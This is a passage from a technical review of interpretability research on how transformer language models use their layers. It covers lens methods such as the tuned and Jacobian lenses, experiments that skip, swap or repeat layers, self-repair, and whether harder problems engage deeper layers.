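In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed lens-based account of refinement, which they call "Guess-then-Refine". They cut Wikipedia passages off at random points and used the published tuned lenses to follow the next-token predictions of GPT2-XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B.

In the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top readings were among the ten most frequent tokens in English Wikipedia, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most frequent made up about 10% of the early readings and roughly four times that share of the final predictions. Gupta and colleagues interpret the early readings as statistical guesses, since the first layers have gathered little of the context and the best available strategy is to predict common words.

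By the final layer, about 80% of the first-layer predictions that were among the ten most frequent tokens had changed, as had nearly all of those outside the thousand most frequent. Predictions from later layers changed less often.

They also recorded the layer at which the eventual prediction first reached the top. These are approximate averages for Pythia 6.9B, which has 32 layers:

| Token the model goes on to predict | Layer at which it first ranks top |
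|---|---|
| Determiner, such as "the" | 5 |
| Noun, verb or adjective | close to 20 |
| Fact that is one token long | 15 |
| Three-token fact, first token | 27 |
| Three-token fact, second token | 20 |
| Three-token fact, third token | 12 |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that easier predictions use less depth. This makes sense for facts, because most of the difficulty lies in the first token of the answer. Once "New" and "York" are in the text, for example, "City" is easy to predict. They suggest that the first token of a long answer needs more layers than a one-token answer because the model also has to predict the rest. For facts the model got wrong, the first token of a long answer no longer needed more layers than a one-token answer, though later tokens still tended to need fewer layers than the first.

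The figure for determiners is less informative. If the early readings are mostly common words, an early reading of "the" will match the final prediction whenever that prediction happens to be "the". A match at layer 5 therefore doesn't show that the network had finished, or even started, working out the answer by then. Gupta and colleagues also recorded the last time a token rises to the top, which gives a similar pattern but doesn't remove this problem.

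### Does the lens supply the guesses?

The logit lens gives the opposite result for the same models. Rare tokens dominate its early-layer predictions, and the most frequent tokens are a minority. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's known failure at early layers. That is plausible, since tens of thousands of tokens count as rare and noisy predictions would mostly be rare tokens. But the early guesses then appear only with a trained lens, and the training could have introduced them.

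A short calculation shows how. Suppose the lens could extract nothing from the vector and had to give the same distribution $q$ every time. The part of the training loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-\sum_v \bar p(v)\log q(v)$$

where $\bar p$ is the average of the model's final outputs, and this is smallest when $q = \bar p$. A lens with no information will therefore learn the model's average output, and its top reading will be a very common token for every text.

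Gupta and colleagues found that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does, so it doesn't inflate common words overall. But a lens with no information would pass that check perfectly. They also argue that a bias from training would show up at every layer, since every layer's lens has the same training objective, whereas common words dominate only in early layers. But a lens falls back on average token probabilities only where it can't read anything better, which one would expect in early layers.

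The strongest check was to retrain the tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B with the contribution of the word "the" to the loss reduced a thousandfold. If the lens had only learned word frequencies, "the" should have nearly vanished from its readings, but it remained the second most common reading in early layers. This is evidence that the early states favour "the", but it isn't conclusive. The model may represent common words in similar ways, in which case training the lens to favour "of" and "a" would also have raised "the".

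Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic found evidence on the other side when they analyzed a tuned lens for the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the first third of the network, removing the constant $b_l$ made the tuned lens's readings almost identical to the logit lens's. The matrix was therefore doing almost nothing, and the tuned lens's whole advantage came from $b_l$, which is the same for every text. They conclude that the lens ignores its input in those layers. That can't be true of every model, because the tuned lens for the 12-layer model in *Darkness Visible* was right 9% of the time after one layer, more than twice its score before any layer had run. It must have been using some information about the text.

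Even if the guesses are real, later layers can replace one without revising it. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", the best reading at the last position may be "the" until attention brings in information about France, and "Paris" afterwards. The later layers may simply write "Paris" into the stream regardless of what a lens would have read before, without any layer examining "the" and rejecting it. The 80% replacement rate doesn't show whether the layers are revising guesses. The ten most frequent tokens together account for 33% of Pythia's final predictions, so even a lens that always guessed the most frequent token would have its guess replaced at least 67% of the time.

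The same ambiguity affects *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers* (2025), which gave GPT-2 questions to answer from several documents. Once the correct answer first appeared, it took more layers to reach its final form when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at the beginning or end. The paper's explanation is that the model needs more refinement in that case, but the relevant information could also arrive later or more weakly. Replacing the early guess and checking whether later layers respond would help to distinguish these explanations, as overwriting the running answer did for the square-root machines.

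### When the lens runs ahead of the model

A trained lens can also mislead by showing an answer before the model has computed it. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the state partway through the network might encode "spider" and "number of legs" but not yet "8". If that combination usually leads the model to output "8" in the training text, the lens will learn to decode it as "8".

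Belrose and colleagues trained the lens to match the model's output instead of the correct answer. They expected this to limit this kind of problem, because the training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts the model hasn't learned. But the output also depends on what the later layers compute, so the training does reward the lens for predicting their results. An affine map can do only a little computation, which limits how much it can predict but doesn't rule out shortcuts like the one from "spider" to 8. The causal tests wouldn't detect such a shortcut either, because removing "spider" from the state would change the lens's reading and the model's output in the same way.

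Gurnee and colleagues observed the problem directly, using an alternative called the Jacobian lens. Instead of fitting a map to the output, they change the vector $h_l$ at one position by a tiny amount and measure how the final vectors respond, at that position and all later ones. The matrix of those responses is a Jacobian. Averaged over a thousand texts, it becomes a map $J_l$ for the layer:

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{Norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

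*A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains why measuring the effect of a tiny change to the state should anticipate later layers less than fitting a map by regression does. A fitted map predicts what the final layer will probably contain when the state encodes basketball, so it includes whatever the later layers usually derive from basketball. A tiny change is too small to set off those further steps, so its effect mostly reflects what the state already contains.

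On a prompt that requires identifying Mars and then giving its colour, the Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens recovered those steps most often and the tuned lens least often. Yet the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the model's output at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was the worst. How well a lens predicts the output is apparently a poor guide to how well it reveals the intermediate steps.

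The intermediate steps also affected the answer. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" in the model's state, the answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. These swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answers themselves, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate step before it has the answer.

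Their arithmetic example bears most directly on the choice between refinement and direct computation. Given "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. In the Jacobian lens, 21 becomes the top prediction about 71% of the way through the network, 42 follows about eight percentage points later, and 49 appears only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that each value matters at the depth where it appears. The model gets 21 by addition, doubles it to get 42, and adds 7 to get 49. So 21 and 42 are inputs to the next operation rather than early attempts at the answer, even though the three numbers approach 49 in shrinking steps, as drafts would. A lens that showed 49 without the intermediate values would have made this look like a single answer becoming more likely across layers.

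*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two small models, and the Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in one and at 22 of 23 in the other. This is a good reason not to assume that the method works everywhere. It is weaker evidence against using the method to find intermediate steps, since Gurnee and colleagues themselves report that the Jacobian lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network. Anthropic's reviewer expects the Jacobian lens to miss concepts that don't correspond to a single token and to give some false positives. The reviewer also notes that most of its measured advantage over the logit lens comes from counting effects on later tokens as well as the next one.

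Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the lens favours particular directions, roughly those along which a small disturbance grows and has consistent effects, so it too gives a selective view. An empty reading from any lens is weak evidence that the information is absent. *LatentLens* (2026) illustrates this for the parts of a language model's state that represent an image. On one model, the logit lens scored 7.1 for interpretable readings, the tuned lens 8.9, and a third method 62.3.

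### One format or many

A tuned lens has a separate map for each layer, so its predictions can improve with depth even if the layers have nothing in common. In an image classifier whose layers detect lines, then curves, then faces, a separate probe at each layer would also classify the object more accurately with depth, even though detecting lines is not an early guess at what the object is.

A stricter test is to use one lens at every layer, which should work if the layers share a running answer. The logit lens does this reasonably well on GPT-2 but badly on BLOOM, OPT 125M and GPT-Neo. On Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens for each layer to every other layer and measured how much worse it predicted. The penalty was small for neighbouring layers and tended to grow with distance. It was larger when a lens trained after layer 5, where a few entries of the vector become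 very large, was applied to the layers before that point.

The format changes slowly, which favours a shared running answer over the classifier's sequence of unrelated features. But a residual network would show some of this even without a shared running answer, because each layer adds to the vector it receives. If the addition is small, the next vector is nearly the same, and the same lens will work almost as well on it.

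Decoding the prediction at every depth wouldn't prove that the layers repeat the same update. The series machine for the square root of 10 keeps its total in one place and one format, so a single lens decodes it perfectly at all four stages, yet each stage computes a different term once. Failing to decode the prediction wouldn't rule out refinement either, because a network that rotated its vectors between steps could refine an answer that no single lens can decode throughout. A shared format makes a repeated update more plausible, but it doesn't show what operation the layers apply to the answer or whether they apply the same one twice.

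### Choosing between A, B, C and D

The lens results on multiple-choice questions look the most like search. Gupta and colleagues gave their models four solved examples of a task and then a new question. The possible answers were the letters A to D in one task and "positive" and "negative" in another. In roughly the first half of the network, the valid options rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, their order changed until one ended up first. Gupta and colleagues describe the model as collecting the options first and then reasoning between them.

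They checked the division with activation patching, which doesn't depend on a lens. They took the vector at the answer position while the model was classifying a text as positive or negative, and copied it into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter if they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" if they did it at a late one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens showed the options gathering among the top predictions. The lens's estimate came later than the switch in Llama3-8B because words such as "neutral", which wasn't an option, stayed near the top.

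This is good evidence that the network computes what kind of answer to give before it computes the specific answer. This order fits direct computation at least as well as refinement, since these are two different computations done in sequence.

A ranking of candidates that changes across layers isn't yet evidence of internal optimization. A lens produces a ranked list from any vector, even a random one, because the output head gives every token a logit. The options may change rank because the model is comparing them, or because separate pieces of evidence, each favouring a different letter, reach the answer position at different layers. In the sentiment task, the average reading favoured "positive" until the last layer, which looks more like a default with a late correction than a comparison between the options.

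To test whether a transformer compares candidates, an experimenter would need to overwrite a score kept separate from the running prediction, like the scores in the search machine. Changing the logits partway through isn't enough, because the residual connection carries whatever the experimenter adds straight to the output. Strengthening candidate B in the middle of the network will tend to make B win even in a transformer that compares nothing.

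## Skipping, swapping and repeating layers

Changing a network's computation is a stronger test than reading its state with a lens. Without retraining a transformer, a researcher can skip a layer, swap two layers or run one twice, then measure how much worse the output gets. Residual connections make this easy. To skip layer $l$, the researcher sets $h_{l+1} = h_l$, so the next layer receives the skipped layer's input.

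If the layers are interchangeable refining steps, skipping one should reduce accuracy only a little, and swapping or repeating layers should do no harm. If each layer instead depends on the result of the one before, any of these changes should break the network.

But the square-root machines show that direct computation doesn't have to be a chain of that kind. Deleting one of the two updates in Newton's machine gives 3.1667, and deleting the third term of the series gives 3.1669, which is practically the same. Repetition distinguishes the two machines, but deletion and reordering don't. So a network that still works after some layers are deleted or reordered probably isn't one long chain, but it doesn't necessarily repeat any operation.

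### The ends and the middle

Belrose and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from transformers, as Veit and colleagues had done with ResNets. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn, and also swapped each pair of adjacent layers, in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. The models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token, and those with more layers held up better. But deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic, and so was swapping the last two layers in Pythia, though not in GPT-2.

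In the middle of the network, swapping two adjacent layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations can run in either order. They suspect that GPT-2 was the more robust family partly because its training used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. GPT-2's layers are also smaller, so each deletion removes less.

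From these results and several others, they propose that language models work in four stages:

| Stage | Proposed job | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Attention goes mostly to the last few tokens; deletion is catastrophic |
| Feature engineering | Work out facts about the context | Earlier work found that probes improve quickly here, while logit lens readings hardly approach the output |
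| Prediction ensembling | Turn those facts into likely next tokens | From about halfway, neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove leftovers and adjust confidence | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

This combines the two accounts. The stages do different jobs, as in direct computation, but the layers within a stage do the same job. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy and that averaging over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

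The case for the third stage is partly circular, because robustness to deletion is one of the reasons to think that layers act as an ensemble. In a separate check, a probe using several promoting or suppressing neurons predicted the ending "-ing" better than a probe using one. This is weak support, because a probe with more inputs will usually do better whether or not the network combines them in the same way.

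### Layers as painters

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made more drastic changes in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They compare the middle layers to painters on an assembly line, who each add a few strokes to a canvas and pass it on. If the painters all understand the same kind of picture, the line should still work if one painter is missing or their order changes.

The main test model was Llama2-7B, which has 32 layers. Sun and colleagues left its first and last layers in place and changed a stretch of the middle, which they made longer and longer. These are the changes in order of harm, judged by the median score over several benchmarks:

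| Change to the middle layers | Harm |
|---|---|
| Run them all on the same input, average the results, and feed the average back in, three times | Least |
| Run them in random order | |
| Run them in reverse order | |
| Run them all on the same input once and average the results | |
| Skip them | |
| Replace each one with a copy of the centre layer | Most, by far |

Running the layers in reverse order worked better than skipping them, so they can use input from layers that don't normally precede them. But they also benefit from one another's output, which would explain why it helps to run them in parallel, average their outputs and feed the average back in. Each extra round lets layers use results that other layers produced in the round before. The best number of rounds grew roughly in proportion to the number of layers running in parallel.

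The last row is the most informative, because replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer was worse than skipping them. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. They also found a more specific cause, which is that the copies pushed the state away from those the later layers had received in training.

A layer that always moves the answer a fixed distance in the right direction would overshoot if repeated, even if its neighbours did much the same job. The small ResNets that Lippl and colleagues trained overshot in this way, although all their blocks shared weights. The repetition experiment is therefore strong evidence against an update that converges, as Newton's rule does, and somewhat weaker evidence against layers having similar jobs.

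Mathematics scores fell the most. Under most of the changes, scores on GSM8K (school word problems) and ARC (science exam questions) fell faster than scores on tests of common sense. One GSM8K problem asks for the total cost of three sets of clothes. With some of its middle layers running in parallel, Llama2-7B still set up the right multiplications, but it gave 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142. The unmodified model got 49.50 and 126. A model can develop its plan for a solution over many written tokens, but it has to work out each product in very few passes through its layers. One would expect those passes to contain a chain of dependent steps, like the 21, 42 and 49 that the Jacobian lens revealed in Claude Opus 4.5.

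### Removing up to half the network

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, investigated how many layers can be removed from a model. They reasoned that if a block of layers hardly changes the state, the layer after it will receive nearly the same input when the block is gone. So for each block size, they looked for the block whose output was closest in direction to its input. This block was usually deep in the network, though it almost never included the last layer. They then removed it and trained the model a little further to correct the mismatch this created.

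On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, accuracy stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The drop came after 45–55% of the layers were removed in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in the Qwen models. The repair training improved accuracy only modestly on this test.

However, Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K and at HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, as soon as it lost any layers. The repaired models' loss on ordinary text also rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed. The missing layers had therefore been contributing to predictions in ways that MMLU doesn't measure.

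Gromov and colleagues considered whether long written answers might make a task fragile, since small errors could build up. But MMLU stayed robust when the model had to write out its reasoning first. They suggest instead that the deeper layers matter less for stored knowledge than for higher-level computation. HellaSwag doesn't fit that suggestion well, because Sun and colleagues had found it among the tasks that depend less on layer order, though the two papers agree about GSM8K.

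### Which layers respond to a missing one

Benchmark scores measure whether a model's final answer is still correct after skipping layers, but not how the remaining layers' computations change. Csordás and colleagues measured these changes layer by layer, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B and mostly on ten GSM8K problems, which they chose because mathematics had proved so sensitive to skipped layers.

They first looked at the undisturbed model, where the layers' contributions change direction near the middle of the network, at about the same depth where their relative size drops. The drop is steepest for attention. A positive cosine between the contribution and the stream suggests that the layer is strengthening what is already there, a negative one that it is erasing something, and a cosine of zero that it is writing something new. The cosine is positive in a few early layers, negative in most of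 the first half, and positive in the second half. However, a layer may erase one thing and write another, and the cosine won't show the new material.

Next they skipped a layer $s$ and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ changed. If $\bar h$ is the state in the run with the skip, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l)-(\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

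Suppose the stream is a single number, $h = 1$, and layer A adds 2 to make it 3. What skipping A does to layer B depends on B's rule:

| Rule for layer B | B normally adds | B adds when A is skipped | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always add 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Add the current value | 3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Close half the gap to 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The last rule is refinement in the strict sense, since B responds to the remaining error, and it has the highest score. A network whose layers correct one another's errors should therefore score high on this test.

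In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the first half greatly changed what later layers contributed, but skipping one in the second half changed it little. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change across all tokens and prompts, so the small effect in the second half isn't due to averaging. The late layers still affected the model's output about as much as the early ones did, so they seem to do important work largely independently of one another.

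Some of the low scores could occur just because the updates are small. If the stream is 100 and layer A adds 2, a layer B that adds a tenth of the current value will contribute 10.2 with A and 10 without it, for a score of only 0.02. If B instead closes half the gap to a target of 105, it will contribute 1.5 with A and 2.5 without it, for a score of 0.67. When updates are small, a low score is therefore weaker evidence against dependence on the whole stream than against error correction.

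The researchers used a second version of the test to find which layers do work that later tokens use. They picked a position in the text, skipped a layer only up to that position, and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top.

The architecture partly explains this. Through attention, later tokens can use what layer 70 computed for an earlier token, but only from layer 71 onwards, so few layers remain to use late results. But that limit tightens gradually with depth, so it doesn't explain why the effect fell sharply around the middle, when dozens of layers remained.

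Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half refines the probabilities for the current token instead of computing intermediate results for reuse. They checked this with the logit lens, whose readings began to approach the final output at about the depth where the effect on later tokens disappeared. This agreement gives some support to their conclusion, but logit lens readings can also improve just because the state has reached a format that the output head can read.

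They also looked for direct links by subtracting one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer and leaving everything else unchanged. The effect was much larger for a few pairs of layers, some of them far apart. Those pairs look like parts of specific mechanisms that span several layers, as direct computation predicts.

The broad pattern held in Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters and in two Qwen 3 models. Qwen 3 32B was different. Its early layers seemed to collect information without building on one another's results from earlier tokens, and the combining began only around layer 40. (Whether harder problems push the work into deeper layers is a separate question, which the same paper also investigates.)

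### When later layers make up for the damage

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that disabling one part of a network may change how the rest behaves, which deletion tests assume does not happen. They gave a 7-billion-parameter language model factual prompts and disabled one attention sublayer at a time, replacing its output with its output for a different prompt. In their examples, a later attention sublayer then contributed more to the answer than it had in the intact network. The model had been trained without dropout, so nothing had obviously prepared it for missing parts.

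This response is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied it in individual attention heads, which run in parallel within an attention sublayer. A head's direct effect is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. If the direct effect is 0.5 but disabling the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair compensated for the other 0.3.

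The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the model did better without the head. At least two causes of the repair have little to do with detecting an error.

One cause of self-repair is the final normalization step. Removing a head's output tends to make the final vector smaller, so rescaling leaves the remaining contributions larger than before. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and rescaling makes every remaining value 2% larger. The other contributions then rise from 9.5 to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no later layer changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this effect accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average.

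The other cause is a later component that normally cancels part of an earlier one's effect. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The partial reversals between neighbouring layers that Patrawala and colleagues measured could have the same effect.

Some self-repair looks more like refinement. In a task where the model has to repeat a name from earlier in the sentence, certain heads copy the name only when heads in earlier layers have failed to. Rushing and Nanda suggest that the earlier heads remove a signal that the name still needs to be copied. They also found heads whose effect shrinks when their own output is added to their input, as if that output marked the job as done. But they noticed no self-repair for some basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token.

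Self-repair makes deletion a poor measure of importance. A part can do essential work in the normal run and still seem dispensable when deleted, because the damaged network reaches the answer in another way. McGrath and colleagues found that, for most prompts and layers, disabling a part did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would cause, even though later layers may also have relied on it.

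### Tables and proteins

Similar tests on other kinds of transformer show which results are specific to language. Balef and colleagues skipped, repeated and swapped layers in their six models for tabular data, using 49 classification tasks. Skipping an early layer generally did the most harm, while skipping a middle or late one did little. Repeating certain layers slightly improved two of the models, as one would expect if those layers refine an answer. Swapping layers did considerably more damage than in language models.

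Those results show that a model can work without a layer and still be harmed when that layer is swapped with another. Balef and colleagues point out that a swap may be harder to recover from because it disturbs two layers at once. They also tracked the recovery with a separately trained decoder at each depth. When they skipped a middle or late layer, accuracy dipped and then recovered as later layers ran, but it didn't recover when they skipped the first layer.

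Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Words to Amino Acids*, applied the skipping measure of Csordás and colleagues to 26 protein models from seven families. These models treat the amino acids of a protein much as language models treat words. Some predict the next amino acid, and others fill in blanks anywhere in the sequence. The fill-in models have no "later tokens", so Siji and colleagues skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at others.

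Late layers again had little influence on subsequent computation, and this pattern usually grew stronger in larger models. In ESM3, which also takes in a protein's structure and function, the least influential layers were instead mainly the earliest ones. The models that fill in blanks had two regions of low influence, one early and one late.

Late layers may depend only weakly on one another because of features these models share, including residual connections and a residual stream that grows with depth. Human language and next-token prediction are evidently not the cause.

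### A different route for each question

These experiments all make the same change for every input. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) instead looked for the best sequence of layers for each question. Starting from the normal order, a search program skipped or repeated blocks of one to four layers, ran the model, and made further changes to the sequences that did well. For more than 75% of the questions a model got right in the normal order, the program found a shorter sequence that also worked. It also found a sequence that gave the right answer for more than 60% of the questions the model had gotten wrong.

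The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the program had access to the correct answers and was rewarded for reaching them. On the easier ARC questions, the base version of Llama 3 3B rose from 27.8% to 95.8%. Most of these questions have four options, so eleven random guesses would include the right one about 96% of the time. Altered sequences aren't independent random guesses, but trying many of them and keeping a success will raise the score even if none improves the model's reasoning.

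Li, Li and Zhou (2026) avoid this problem in a follow-up, *Skip a Layer or Loop It?*, by training a small network to choose the layer sequence from the question alone. Accuracy on mathematics benchmarks still improved over the normal order, often with fewer layers. So on some questions, running certain layers hurts accuracy and repeating others improves it.

Most blocks in the successful sequences were one or two layers long and ran at most one extra time. This is compatible with the failure of Sun and colleagues' copies, where one layer ran many times in a row. In models not trained to loop, layers can sometimes make use of a second pass, but there is little sign that they would settle on an answer if they kept going.

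### Refinement, redundancy or independence

Three explanations could account for the robustness of the middle and late layers. The layers may repeatedly correct a shared answer, several may do the same work, or each may add something useful without depending much on the others.

Backup heads are a clear example of spare copies, and spare copies would also explain why MMLU scores hold steady as layers are deleted, then collapse past a threshold. But if most late layers were spares, deleting them would do no harm at first. Instead, GSM8K scores and the loss on ordinary text get worse immediately. The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B also matter to its output about as much as the early ones.

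Repeated correction is also consistent with the backup heads, the lens readings and the slight gains from running some layers again. It is harder to reconcile with the results of copying the centre layer and with the low scores in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where error-correcting layers should have responded strongly to a skip.

Independent contributions are the best explanation for that second half. The layers improve the prediction, as Csordás and colleagues say, but they work more like the series machine than like Newton's rule. They aren't completely independent, since Patrawala and colleagues showed that a layer can adjust to what the previous one wrote. The independence also doesn't extend to the whole network. Later layers can't replace the work of the first ones, and the arithmetic errors suggest that some calculations in the middle have to happen in order.

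The same results provide very little evidence about internal optimization. The search machine for the square root of 10 also returns a close answer when one of its rounds is deleted. Without its last round it returns 3.16 instead of 3.162, and without its middle round it returns 3.195. A network could likewise spread a search over many layers, or contain several copies of the routine that scores candidates, and self-repair could hide the loss of one copy. Fragility isn't evidence of search either, because multiplication breaks easily and involves no competing candidates.

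Benchmark averages also make it hard to rule out search. If a network searched on only one question in a hundred, a deletion that destroyed the search would lower its score by at most one percentage point.

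## Whether harder problems use more layers

Experiments that delete or shuffle layers show how a network performs when damaged. Researchers can also leave the network intact and vary the difficulty of the problems. A layer can use only what earlier layers have produced. If a problem takes three steps and each depends on the one before, a model that works through them in a single pass must do the third step in a later layer than the second. The model should therefore use more layers on problems with more such steps.

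An ordinary transformer runs every layer for every token, so "using more layers" here means that more layers, or later ones, affect the result. Csordás and colleagues looked for this effect and found no sign of it. Several later experiments found signs of it, most clearly in models trained on the task.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues started from their layer-skipping test, which gives each layer $l$ an importance $e_l$. This is the average change in later layers' contributions, at later tokens, when layer $l$ is missing. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance:

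$$d = \sum_{l=1}^{L} l\,\frac{e_l}{\sum_{m=1}^{L} e_m}$$

If four layers have importances of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is (4 + 6 + 6 + 4)/10 = 2. If a harder problem raises the last layer's importance from 1 to 3, the score rises to 28/12, or 2.33.

MATH is a set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE is a set of questions that each chain together a known number of facts, called hops. The score didn't rise with difficulty on MATH or with the number of hops on MQuAKE in any of the Llama and Qwen models tested.

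With only 20 examples at each level, the test could miss a small shift. The score also measures the balance between early and late layers. If the four importances became 8, 6, 2 and 3, the last layer would matter three times as much as before, but the score would still be 2 because the early layers had gained too. The score counts only effects on later tokens, so it misses anything a late layer does solely for the current token's prediction.

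### When the network stops reading a token

Residual erasure measures how deep into the network a token's information is still used. Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's vector at one layer with an average vector and measured how much the answer changed. If erasing the vector at layer 20 makes no difference, any information from that token that affects the answer has already been passed to other tokens.

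In Llama 3.1 8B, every part of an arithmetic problem stayed important until about the middle of the network. If the model solved (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 one step at a time across its layers, the 7 should have stayed important for longer than the 4, because it is needed only for the last step. Integrated gradients, a method that estimates each vector's contribution by adding up the output's sensitivity as the vector moves from a baseline to its real value, gave the same result. A two-hop question gave a less clear result, though the second half of the network again contributed little. Qwen 3 models used the tokens through more layers, but they did not use the tokens for later steps for longer than those for earlier steps.

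These were individual prompts. Once the position that produces the answer has copied all the numbers, the network stops reading their original vectors, so the method can't detect whether that position then does the calculation one step at a time. In Claude Opus 4.5, the Jacobian lens showed 21, 42 and 49 emerging in sequence in the last 30% of the network. A shared cut-off therefore shows that the network read the numbers to the same depth, but not that it combined them in one step.

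### Stretching a shallow model

Csordás and colleagues also asked what a deeper model does with its extra layers. They took two Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and trained a linear map from every layer of the smaller to every layer of the larger. The smaller has 28 layers and the larger 48, which makes 1,344 maps. The error of each map is

$$\frac{\lVert h^{\text{large}}_l - f_{lm}(h^{\text{small}}_m)\rVert}{\lVert h^{\text{large}}_l\rVert}$$

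where $f_{lm}$ is the map from layer $m$ of the small model to layer $l$ of the large one. If the larger model did something new with its extra layers, some of them should have had no good match. Instead, layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 14 of 28 corresponds roughly to layer 24 of 48. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model spreads the same kind of computation over more, smaller steps.

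Csordás and colleagues compared only one pair of models, because training the maps took 80 GPU-days. The matching shows that the two models do similar things in a similar order, but even the best match can leave much unexplained, and the larger model's new results could be in that remainder. Extra layers do seem to improve performance. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, depth predicted performance even after they controlled for width.

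Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the null result to models trained to write out long chains of reasoning. They compared a common-sense test, school word problems and competition mathematics, using three markers of the depth at which a model turns from computing to refining:

- the layer where contributions stop opposing the residual stream and start reinforcing it
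- the layer where the logit lens's KL divergence from the final output falls below half its maximum
- the layer where the lens's top five tokens first overlap the final top five by more than 0.3

For the 32-billion-parameter base model, which has 64 layers, the first marker fell at layers 43, 46 and 46 on the three tests. The markers fell no deeper in the reasoning models than in the models they came from. But Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the markers are somewhat unstable. For one small reasoning model, the second marker fell at layers 20, 1 and 24. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) used the third marker on questions about tables and found that fine-tuning on tables hardly moved it.

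### Family stories of known length

In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026), Curth, Lawrence and colleagues suspected that earlier tests defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens. They used short stories in which each sentence gives one family relation, such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth". Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply the next word. The number of relations to combine ranged from 2 to 10.

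In most of the smaller pretrained models, the logit lens showed the correct answer starting to emerge at the same layer regardless of story length. In four larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B, it started to emerge several layers earlier for short stories. Some of that gap could come from differences in accuracy, because the curve ends lower for stories a model often gets wrong, which can make it look as if it started rising later.

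Activation patching avoids that problem. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, then restored the original vector at a single position and layer and checked whether the original answer came back. If restoring the vector at the changed word brings the answer back, other positions haven't yet used that word. In longer stories, other positions generally picked up the information at earlier layers. The extra layers used for longer stories were therefore early ones, because the model began combining relations sooner. The depth score wouldn't detect this, because it rises only when importance shifts towards later layers.

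The effect was clearer after Curth and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. Answers to longer stories emerged later, and the models used much more of their depth to combine relations. But the models also lost the ability to write ordinary text and did worse on stories with 11 to 15 relations. When the researchers trained only small additions to the attention weights, the models kept their general ability and handled the longer stories. Their answers emerged at about the same layer for every length, though they also used more layers to combine relations in longer stories.

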